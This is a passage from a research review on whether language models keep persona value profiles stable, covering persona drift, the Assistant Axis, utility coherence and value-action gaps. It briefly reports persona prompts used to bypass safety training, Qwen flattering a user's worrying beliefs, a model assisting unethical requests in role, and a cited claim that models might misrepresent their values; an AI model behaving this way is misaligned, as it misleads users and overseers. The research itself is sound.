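Each character still had much the same order of values whatever the topic, but the differences between characters became unreliable. If the characters' values had become random, both measures should have fallen. The pattern is what we would expect if all the characters were moving towards one shared profile. In the extreme case, a model that ignored its persona and always gave the same answers would have perfect ipsative stability.

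The researchers tested this explanation by giving Mixtral the questionnaire with no persona and no conversation to get its default profile. They then correlated each character's order of values with the default order. As conversations got longer and rank-order stability fell, the characters' profiles became more similar to the default.

Convergence alone would not change the order of the characters, but it would make the order easier to reverse. Suppose Gandalf's centred Benevolence score is +1.5, Sauron's is −1.5 and the default is +1. If both characters move nine-tenths of the way to the default, Gandalf ends at +1.05 and Sauron at +0.75. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 0.3, so a conversation that lowers Gandalf's score by 0.2 and raises Sauron's by 0.2 would reverse their order.

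A further comparison supports this account, as different topics seem to have changed the characters' order in different ways. Kovač and colleagues also recorded the order immediately after the persona instruction, before any conversation. In longer conversations, it moved away from this starting order, but the orders after different topics differed even more from one another.

### Coins, lost gold and prayer

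The questionnaire asks characters to describe themselves, so the researchers also gave the models three decision tasks. In the donation task, a Tolkien character with ten silver coins meets a beggar who is an elf, dwarf, orc, human or hobbit. In the stealing task, the character finds a bag of gold labelled with the owner's name and can keep it, hand it to a bartender or take it to the owner. In the religion task, a famous real person decides how much time to set aside for activities such as prayer and reading holy texts. The researchers then measured whether the characters' ranking, for example from most to least generous, stayed the same after different conversations.

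| Task | Highest rank-order stability | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.68 | Qwen-72B |
| Donation | 0.31 | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
| Stealing | 0.16 | GPT-3.5 (older version) |

Religion may be the easiest task because the answers are often public record, whereas how much Gandalf would give to an orc is harder to look up. The real people include Pope Francis, Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama, and a model can rank them above John Lennon on prayer without representing their other values well.

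As expected, Mixtral's characters with higher questionnaire scores for Benevolence and Universalism donated more coins, and those with higher scores for Power and Achievement donated fewer. But these correlations were weak, at less than 0.3 even for Benevolence. A stable questionnaire score would therefore still be a poor predictor of a particular character's donations.

### Newer models on a harder test

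The models in this experiment are now old, and most of the evidence comes from three-message conversations in English on five topics. When Kovač and colleagues added nine more contexts, average stability was 0.33 for Mixtral and 0.22 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, and stability tended to be lower in contexts with long opening messages. The personas were also all famous figures, such as Gandalf and Einstein, who are covered extensively in training data, so these results may not carry over to an invented survey respondent described in three sentences.

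The study came mostly from members of the Flowers Team, a research group at the French institute Inria. The team has since tested newer models for its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which lists 31 models with downloadable weights. The leaderboard uses 50 new personas, balanced by gender, and contexts of up to 6,000 tokens, some built from Reddit posts. In some conversations, the other speaker also plays a persona instead of an ordinary user.

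The Flowers Team also makes the test more demanding by giving each persona a different conversation in most of the leaderboard's contexts. In the original experiment, all the characters discussed the same topic before answering, so if chess lowered everyone's Benevolence score equally, their order stayed the same. With different conversations, a topic that lowers Benevolence affects only some of the personas and can change their order. This is closer to a simulated society, whose members would not all have discussed the same topic.

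| Model | Rank-order stability (higher is better) | CFI (above 0.90 is acceptable) | SRMR (below 0.08 is reasonable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.810 | 0.707 | 0.248 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.809 | 0.693 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.679 | 0.719 | 0.246 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct | 0.497 | 0.698 | 0.272 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.281 | 0.467 | 0.522 |
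| Phi-4 | 0.099 | 0.427 | 0.527 |
| Dummy baseline | −0.009 | 0.376 | 0.622 |

Mixtral, the best model in the original experiment, scores 0.281 here, while the best newer models score about 0.81. They all took the same test, so this is a real improvement, and the original results greatly understate what later models can do. A score of 0.81 is higher than any of the human figures above, but it does not show that the models are as stable as people, because the comparison still favours the models.

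Newer and larger models are not always more stable. Within the Llama 3 series, stability rises steadily with size, from 0.018 at 1 billion parameters to 0.810 for the best 70-billion model. But Qwen3-235B is less stable than the much smaller Qwen3-32B (0.736), and Phi-4 is barely more stable than the dummy. The list includes no models released after spring 2025 and no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

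The leaderboard also reports how well a model's answers fit Schwartz's theory. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the expected grouping of questionnaire items fits the answers than a simple baseline does. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the gap between the observed relationships among items and those the theory implies. Stress measures how far the items depart from the value circle, where 0.1 is fair and 0.2 is poor. The best stress score is 0.151.

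No model reaches the acceptable level on any of these measures. Llama-3.3-70B keeps its personas in order almost as consistently as Qwen2.5-VL-72B does, but its answers fit the theory much less well. These statistics can be unreliable with only 50 simulated respondents, so the thresholds may be too strict. Still, a model can reproduce the same differences between personas even if the questionnaire items don't measure the ten values properly.

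### Why personas fade

Some of the convergence in Mixtral's characters could come from the model talking to itself rather than from the length of the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that when two copies of the same model talk to each other, they tend to end up giving similar replies that are characteristic of that model, whatever the topic.

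Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by giving every model the same prepared user messages. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In one kind of dialogue, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, what its favourite book was. In the other, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon.

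The models still drifted from their assigned characters during the dialogues. The researchers measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) at several points in each dialogue, and found that they moved away from those of the assigned character and towards those of the same model without a persona. By the end, 41 percent fewer word patterns distinguished the characters' replies from the model's ordinary ones. Larger models drifted less. The drift was not caused by a lack of context space, since every dialogue fitted easily within the model's maximum context.

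These results concern personality and style, so they only indirectly support the finding about values. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) also used prepared user messages and found that sarcastic and cold personas drifted back towards each model's usual style over 100 turns.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded faster when users made ordinary requests than when they interviewed the character. An ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, calls for an assistant's answer, and each such answer adds more assistant-like text to the context. Kovač and colleagues used grammar and history questions, which are also ordinary requests, and this may help explain why their characters converged on the default profile.

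A questionnaire can also miss fading that is visible in conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The models filled in a symptom questionnaire at three points during 18-turn conversations. Those three models also rated, as observers, the symptoms visible in the text. Both scales ran from 0 to 36.

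For personas with strong symptoms, the questionnaire score rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, while the observers' rating fell by 3.5. The drop in the observers' rating was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude. This may be because the questionnaire covers the same symptoms as the persona instruction, which cues the model to play its role just before it answers. Value questionnaires could have the same effect. A model might then score well on the leaderboard while its characters grow more alike in conversation.

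### Drift away from the assistant

A model without an assigned persona can also lose its character as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in it that correspond to something meaningful.

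Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts per role. Another model removed the replies that did not express the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and did the same for the model's ordinary replies:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across fully played roles

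This direction lies close to the first principal component of the roles, the direction along which they differ most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are near the assistant end, while bards, ghosts and tricksters are near the other. When the researchers pushed the models' activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim a human or other non-assistant identity.

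They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. In one conversation, a user's family was worried about his beliefs, and Qwen told him he was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

The drift depended more on what users said than on how long they talked. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. This suggests that the position depends much more on the latest message than on the model's previous position.

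Models in both kinds of experiment seem to do what the conversation calls for, which would reconcile this finding with the earlier results, in which characters drifted towards the assistant. In an example from Lu and colleagues, Qwen plays an information broker involved in insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the assistant, while requests for practical explanations moved it back. After enough requests for explanations, it refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

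Later work suggests that even coding can change how a model talks about itself afterwards. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted records of real programming sessions at various points and asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might say that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length, so length alone could not explain the difference.

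In one long session, 17 of 23 models moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was generally present early and did not keep growing. Its size is uncertain because, when the researchers extended the study to 57 sessions, ratings from the five judge models differed even on its average direction. In a September 2026 extension, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.2 points, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted.

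This need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant end. Their measurements were taken while models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues stopped the work to ask personal questions. Value questionnaires given after a chess game also test the model outside the task, so a model that behaves like a normal assistant during the game may still answer them differently afterwards.

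Lu and colleagues also tested a way to stop the drift, which they call activation capping. At selected layers of the model, they replace each activation h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the activation is already at or above τ, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it back up to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The researchers have not tested it on frontier or reasoning models, and their conversations used simulated users.

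The axis measures how much a model resembles its usual assistant, not what values it expresses. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Capping can therefore keep an assistant in character, but it is poorly suited to simulating a varied population. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the insider-trading broker, Qwen still played the role but refused unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Capping might similarly leave a model speaking like Sauron without expressing his values.

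## The default value profile and whether it is the model's own

A model's default profile is the value profile it shows when nobody has given it a persona or told it which values to express. In long conversations, the characters Mixtral played moved towards its default profile. Researchers usually measure this profile by sending a questionnaire with an empty system prompt. The result doesn't isolate the model's own values from context, because the questionnaire is still in a particular language and format, and instruction training has taught the model to answer as an assistant.

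### Three accounts

On the first account, training gives a model a stable core of values, which the default profile reveals. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that value systems emerge in language models as they get larger. Its evidence is that the models' choices on many unrelated questions increasingly follow a single ranking. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure behind its judgements in different contexts. The paper compares this structure to a crystal that forms when training compresses many human viewpoints into one configuration.

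Others think that a model contains a mixture of perspectives and that the context selects one. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) reject the idea of a model as an individual, because its training texts come from many people and communities and it can simulate any of them. They compare prompting to measuring a quantum particle, which is in a superposition of states until the measurement yields one of them. In their view, every use of a model induces some perspective, so the default profile belongs to whichever perspective a questionnaire induces when given without other context. Zhang and colleagues used the same analogy in their study of value conflicts.

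The philosopher Murray Shanahan and colleagues had earlier described this as role-play, in which a model takes on a character that suits the context. Kovač and colleagues use the broader idea of a perspective, which also applies to text that doesn't represent a character, such as a log file produced by a machine or code written by thousands of people.

The third account treats the default profile as an artefact of elicitation. A questionnaire requires answers, and researchers can score any set of answers. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) argues, more mildly, that cultural patterns in a model's output are real regularities produced by training and deployment, but not internalised beliefs or values. On this view, a profile could recur reliably without being a set of values.

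The argument that a model has core values depends on four premises: its choices form a single ranking, the ranking persists when the context changes, training produced it, and it affects what the model does elsewhere.

### Whether a model's choices fit together

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed two descriptions at a time to 23 models, the newest from 2024, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

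From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. Each utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a car has a mean utility of 1.0, a parrot has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6 divided by √0.36 is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the car 84 percent of the time. If a model's choices were haphazard, no set of utilities would predict them well.

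The larger the model, the better its utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would make a quarter of triples cyclic, but fewer than 1 percent were cyclic in the largest models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and subject.

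Mazeika and colleagues also offer an explanation for some of the order effects that sceptics point to. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which improved the fit of the utilities. But averaging would improve the fit whatever caused the bias, so the results from varying the sum are better evidence of indifference.

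Even with this explanation, the finding that GPT-4o values some nationalities above others remains in doubt. If GPT-4o were indifferent between two countries and showed this by always answering "A", averaging would have given the countries equal utilities. The utilities were unequal, even though GPT-4o expressed no preference between countries when Khan and colleagues let it decline to choose.

Researchers can also fit utilities well to a fixed set of choices without learning how the model would choose in new cases. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore varied the outcomes themselves. For example, a model that prefers a modest gain in press freedom to a new museum should also prefer a large gain in press freedom to the same museum.

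One study took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave 100 ladders of seven steps. Each model compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell as the steps got stronger. Over 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they correctly picked the stronger one 97.3 percent of the time.

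| Model | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were not more coherent. All three GPT-5.4 models performed much better when they reasoned before answering, but GLM-4.5 performed worse. Pass rates were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom and highest for those about the survival of people and other species.

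A model fails a ladder if the rate at which it chooses the ladder outcome falls even slightly at any step. If each of the six steps had the same independent chance of passing, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would correspond to about 92 percent per step. But a model also passes if it chooses the fixed alternative every time, however strong the ladder outcome becomes, because its rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices were also unusually insensitive to the steps, so its score may partly reflect that insensitivity.

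Ajayi and colleagues also found that a simple rule based on a step's position predicted held-out choices much better than the same rule with the steps shuffled. So the first premise holds in a weak form, in that models' choices follow a rough order that generalises to new cases. The order is too uneven to support precise claims, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another.

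### Whether the ranking survives a change of context

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

Kovač and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023 with an early version of GPT-3.5. They gave it the Portrait Values Questionnaire after conversations on five unrelated topics and after the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre. They also placed the questionnaire inside different text formats, such as Python code or a configuration file. Conversation topic and text format significantly changed the scores of all ten values, and music genre changed every score except Power. Benevolence and Universalism scores were lower when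 the question appeared as C++ code instead of chat.

These results are compatible. GPT-3.5 is the older model, and a statistical test over 50 orderings of the answers can detect small shifts. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* also range from getting a parrot to saving a child from a terminal illness. A ranking over such a wide range can stay much the same even when similar outcomes change places.

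Personas are a harder test because they give the model a reason to change its answers. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, generated personas by randomly drawing age, sex, income, education, occupation, ethnic group, religion and country. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered two questionnaires as each of 200 personas. One measured Schwartz's values and the other measured five moral foundations: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. On average, about 60 percent of a model's responses fell on a single option, regardless of persona.

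They measure this persistence with an inertia index:

I = 1 − H ÷ log₂ 6

H is the entropy of the answers over the six options, so I is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are evenly spread. Fairness scored 0.50 and harm 0.46. For both, around 90 percent of answers fell on two adjacent options. Group loyalty, authority and purity scored between 0.17 and 0.20.

Some values changed considerably with the persona. In the three models for which Lee and colleagues could separate the effects of each attribute, the average Tradition score rose from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a much smaller effect on Universalism, and the persona's sex hardly affected any value. The researchers suggest that safety training fixes harm avoidance and fairness in place but leaves values that vary between cultures easier to change. They also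 warn that the effect of religion may reflect a stereotype.

They repeated the experiment with two more sets of 200 random personas, and the results for the three sets correlated at about 0.99. They take this as proof that the bias belongs to the model. But the correlation appears to compare averages over each set, and two large random samples from the same population will have similar averages even if the individuals in them differ greatly.

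The concentrated answers are better evidence, but the study has no human answers to compare them with. One item says hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do, and most people of any age or religion might agree. The scores also depend on the order of the questionnaire's items. Randomizing the order lowered the score for harm, corrected for the average rating, from 0.60 to 0.14, below the score for purity.

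Telling a model that it is a named person can change the values it expresses much more than giving it a list of demographic facts. In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular American politician and measured its utilities again. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Since the same weights can produce such different rankings on request, a coherent ranking does not by itself show that the values are the model's own. The default profile might come from one more character, the assistant. This fits the mixture account well, though someone who believes the model has core values could reply that an actor who plays many characters also has values of their own.

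### A hundred and six models on a map of human values

If training produces the default profile, models that learned from similar data should have similar profiles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because their training texts overlap. They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activations, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the model computes something that tracks its choices before it answers, which is hard to explain if the choices are noise. But the ranking it computes may not be its own, since a model playing Trump must compute his preferences too.

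In the largest comparison of default profiles with people, Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 242 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open. Each question appeared in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. Most of the prompts described a situation, so the profiles are not strictly defaults, but the researchers use them to look for a centre around which each model's answers vary.

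To compare the models with about 95,000 survey respondents, the researchers converted all the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Five language models decided which values each question measured, by majority vote. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each value. They then treated each model, and each country's respondents, as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread, and measured the distance between clouds:

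W₂² = (distance between the centres)² + (a term for the difference in spread and shape)

Most of the models were further from their nearest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). Differences in where the answers centre accounted for about 91.9 percent of the squared distance between models and people. The models' answers also vary little, and 11 of 21 representative models had less variance than the respondents of any country.

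The values of most of the closed models were closest to those of a cluster of people who score high on Stimulation, Power and Self-Direction. Only 10.5 percent of respondents belong to this cluster. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models have their own values, concentrated at one edge of the human range, and that they cannot stand in for diverse human populations.

Much of this result depends on how survey answers are converted into values. All five language models matched a question about the importance of friends to Stimulation and Conformity, though Benevolence seems a more natural fit. A model that calls friends very important therefore scores higher on both Stimulation and Conformity, which are on opposing sides of the value circle. The same conversion applies to people and models, so identical answers get identical scores. But it can mislabel a difference, so the finding that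 models resemble people who seek novelty and power is much less secure than the finding that they answer differently from people.

The scores also appear not to be centred, so a habit of choosing the strongest answer could move a model away from the human average without changing its priorities. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the global human average. Spread evenly over ten values, that is a difference of 0.48 on each, almost half the scale. This looks more like a habit of extreme answering than an unusual set of priorities.

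The comparison of variance has the same weakness as the correlations that Rozen and colleagues tested, because it compares one model with thousands of different people. One person answering in 625 imagined situations would probably also vary less than a nation. Low variance is a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to represent a population, but it does not make the model unlike an individual. Claude Opus 4.6's distance from the global average was 0.608, not much more than the average distance between people, which was 0.527. Not every model has low variance, either. On the researchers' two-dimensional map, the answers of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more than twice as dispersed as those of any other model listed. The researchers do not explain why.

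### Swing and rigidity

Zhang, Chen and colleagues see a paradox in two behaviours, which they call swing and rigidity. Swing is the unpredictable change in a model's answers when a question is repeated or slightly reworded. Rigidity is the model's tendency to return to certain stances whatever the prompt, even when given instructions meant to correct them. A stable core would explain both if answers varied around a fixed centre.

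Their first evidence is a test of how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict which emoji belongs with a tweet. Each model received each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.2. The models answered more than half of the prompts inconsistently, but their answers to mathematics problems were stable. To measure rigidity, the researchers subtracted accuracy from consistency (the share of runs that gave the most common answer). If a model picks the same wrong emoji four times and the right one once, its consistency is 0.8, its accuracy is 0.2 and the gap is 0.6. The average gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.

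This test doesn't support using either term to describe values. The prompts were identical, so the variation came from random sampling and doesn't show how the models respond to rewording. The models received no corrective instruction, so the test can't show whether they would resist one. When a model repeatedly guesses a heart where the tweet's author used a smiling face, it is mispredicting someone else's choice, which is not evidence of its own priorities.

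The results from the 625 contexts are more informative. Situational pressure shifted Power, Stimulation and Hedonism most, and Universalism and Benevolence least. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found for harm and fairness, though they used different questions and varied the context in a different way. But the same study found that a prompt alone could shift most of the ten values in two small models, so any rigidity is limited to some values.

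### Whether the preferences affect anything else

A ranking would matter little if it appeared only when someone asked for it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answers with the utilities estimated from A-or-B choices. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is evidence that the ranking is not purely an artefact of the A-or-B format, but naming a painting to save is still close to stating a preference.

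Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work when it could bring about an outcome they prefer. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome ranked high in that model's own utilities in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, then judged which of the two texts was better.

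| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference on any task. The other comparisons show that the judges could detect better work and that the models could produce it when prompted. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model.

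That conclusion is sound for incentives, but it does not rule out values in a wider sense. Developers train assistants to do good work for whoever asks, which could hide a real preference. Similarly, a conscientious translator does not do worse work because the client will give the profits to a charity the translator likes less. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals did follow the models' measured preferences.

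The harmful outcomes are an exception. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before judging the texts. The remaining texts were still worse than those written with no stated outcome. Harm avoidance is the best candidate for a core value because it persists across random personas and also affects the quality of ordinary work. No comparable evidence exists for a model's ranking of countries or religions.

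### An observation that would separate the accounts

None of these studies compares the three accounts directly, but one experiment could. Researchers would recruit people with varied values and have them fill in a value questionnaire and make choices in realistic scenarios. The researchers would then write a persona for each person and have a model do both tasks as each persona. They would measure the error, which is the difference between the model's profile for a persona and the real person's.

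Suppose the model's default profile puts Universalism first. If the model has a core, it should portray both conservative and progressive people as too universalist, in the questionnaire and in the scenarios. If the default profile is an artefact of elicitation, the errors should lean the same way within the questionnaire but not carry over to the scenarios. If context selects from a mixture, the errors should differ between personas and shrink as the persona descriptions become more detailed.

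A mixture of perspectives would be harder to distinguish from a core set of values if instruction training had made the assistant by far the most likely perspective. The assistant's values would fill in whatever a short persona left unspecified, so the errors would again lean towards the default. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by gradually adding detail to the personas. An error that eventually disappears would suggest that the assistant's values were only filling gaps, while one that levels off above zero would suggest that the model has some values the context cannot replace. Running the same test on the base model would show whether those values came from instruction training.

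## Stated values and choices between conflicting values

A model can express values by endorsing them in the abstract, choosing between them in a concrete case or acting on them in a task, and its priorities can differ between these. On a questionnaire, it might rate both Security and Self-Direction as very important without having to choose between them. But a user who asks whether to keep a safe job under a controlling boss needs advice that favours one of them. A model that advises caution might still take large risks when it manages the user's savings itself.

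### Why a priority needs a conflict

Rating values one at a time does not force a model to rank them by priority. A model could answer "very much like me" to all 40 portraits of the PVQ-40. Usually its ratings differ a little, and centring turns those differences into a profile. But average ratings of 5.2 for Security and 5.0 for Self-Direction are weak evidence of which the model would recommend to a user who can have only one.

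Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones, which people show in their choices when they face trade-offs. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, treating the principles a model gives in response to general questions as stated preferences and its decisions in detailed scenarios as revealed ones. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) argues for using scenarios rather than stated preferences to predict risks, because a capable model could selectively misrepresent its values. However, a model's choice in a scenario is still an answer to a hypothetical question and has no consequences for the model, so the model might act differently in a real task.

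### From questionnaire to conflict

Zhang and colleagues derived their conflicts from Schwartz's circle of values. Pairing Power and Achievement with Universalism and Benevolence gives four conflicts. Pairing Self-Direction, Stimulation and Hedonism with Security, Conformity and Tradition gives nine more, but they dropped Hedonism against Security because Hedonism conflicts mainly with Conformity and Tradition. For each of the remaining 12 pairs, they wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario, which made 36 templates with blanks for details. GPT-4o filled in the blanks and wrote five versions of each story.

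In the neutral condition, the prompt ends by asking what the people in the story should do and why. Some other conditions assign the model a role or put it under pressure, and both change its priorities. The full set has 1,440 questions, but the comparison with the questionnaire needs only the 180 neutral ones.

GPT-4o also judged the replies, rating from 1 to 6 how much each reply's author resembled someone guided by each of the two conflicting values. As a check, three undergraduates rated 150 replies. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' ratings at 0.75 on average, and the students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.76. The 150 replies came from six of the ten models, not including GPT-5.6 Sol.

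In one scenario, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets Security against Self-Direction. Suppose a model has rated the portraits for both values at 5, but recommends rejecting the proposal and letting the police monitor named suspects with a court's permission. The judge might rate this reply 3 for Security and 6 for Self-Direction. If the model's average over all its conflict ratings is 4, the centred scores are −1 and +2, which show a priority for Self-Direction that the questionnaire did not.

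A free-text reply can also avoid the conflict by proposing a compromise that serves both values. GPT-5.6 Sol's centred scores in the neutral conflicts were well above zero for both Security (+1.98) and Self-Direction (+1.13).

Zhang and colleagues then subtracted each value's relative priority on the PVQ-40 from its relative priority in the neutral conflicts:

| Value | Mean change | Models that moved this way |
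|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-Direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

The other four values moved less consistently, and the models split evenly on Achievement and Security. Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities, such as personal choice and the welfare of people close by. Universalism still ranked first for Qwen3-Max and second for GPT-5.2 in the neutral conflicts, so a fall in priority does not mean that the models reject a value.

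The pairings cannot fully explain why some values rose and others fell. Each value is paired only with opposing values, so Benevolence might have risen because it is always paired with Power or Achievement, which the models rank low. But Universalism is paired with the same two values, and it fell. Tradition and Conformity also share their opposites, yet one rose and the other fell.

The stakes in the scenarios may matter more. In one version of a conflict between Achievement and Benevolence, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse from a heart attack. Almost anyone would advise the athlete to stop, however much they value success. A model that gives this advice might still advise running on if the rival had only dropped a water bottle. Its choice therefore shows which value it prioritizes only at the stakes the scenario's writers chose. Researchers could raise the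 stakes step by step, as Ajayi and colleagues did with their ladders of outcomes, to find where a model's recommendation changes.

### The value-action gap

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values language models endorse with the actions they choose in the same setting. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria, and took 56 specific values from Schwartz, such as loyalty and social power. For each value in each setting, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, making 14,784 actions in total. Seven models then rated their agreement with each value and, separately, chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged the answers over eight prompts and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree".

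They measured how well the two answers matched with an F1 score, which here amounts to

F1 = 2 × (both disagree) ÷ (2 × (both disagree) + mismatches)

GPT-4o mini had the highest F1 score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest, 0.18. Shen and colleagues conclude that models' stated values align poorly with their actions. But their F1 formula leaves out cases in which a model both endorses a value and picks the action that expresses it, which are the large majority. Suppose that in 100 pairs of answers, both answers endorse the value in 75 pairs, both reject it in 10, and the two conflict in 15. The answers match in 85 percent of pairs, but F1 is only 20/35, or 0.57.

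The raw counts, out of 7,392 pairs of answers per model, show a smaller gap:

| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in favour of it | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

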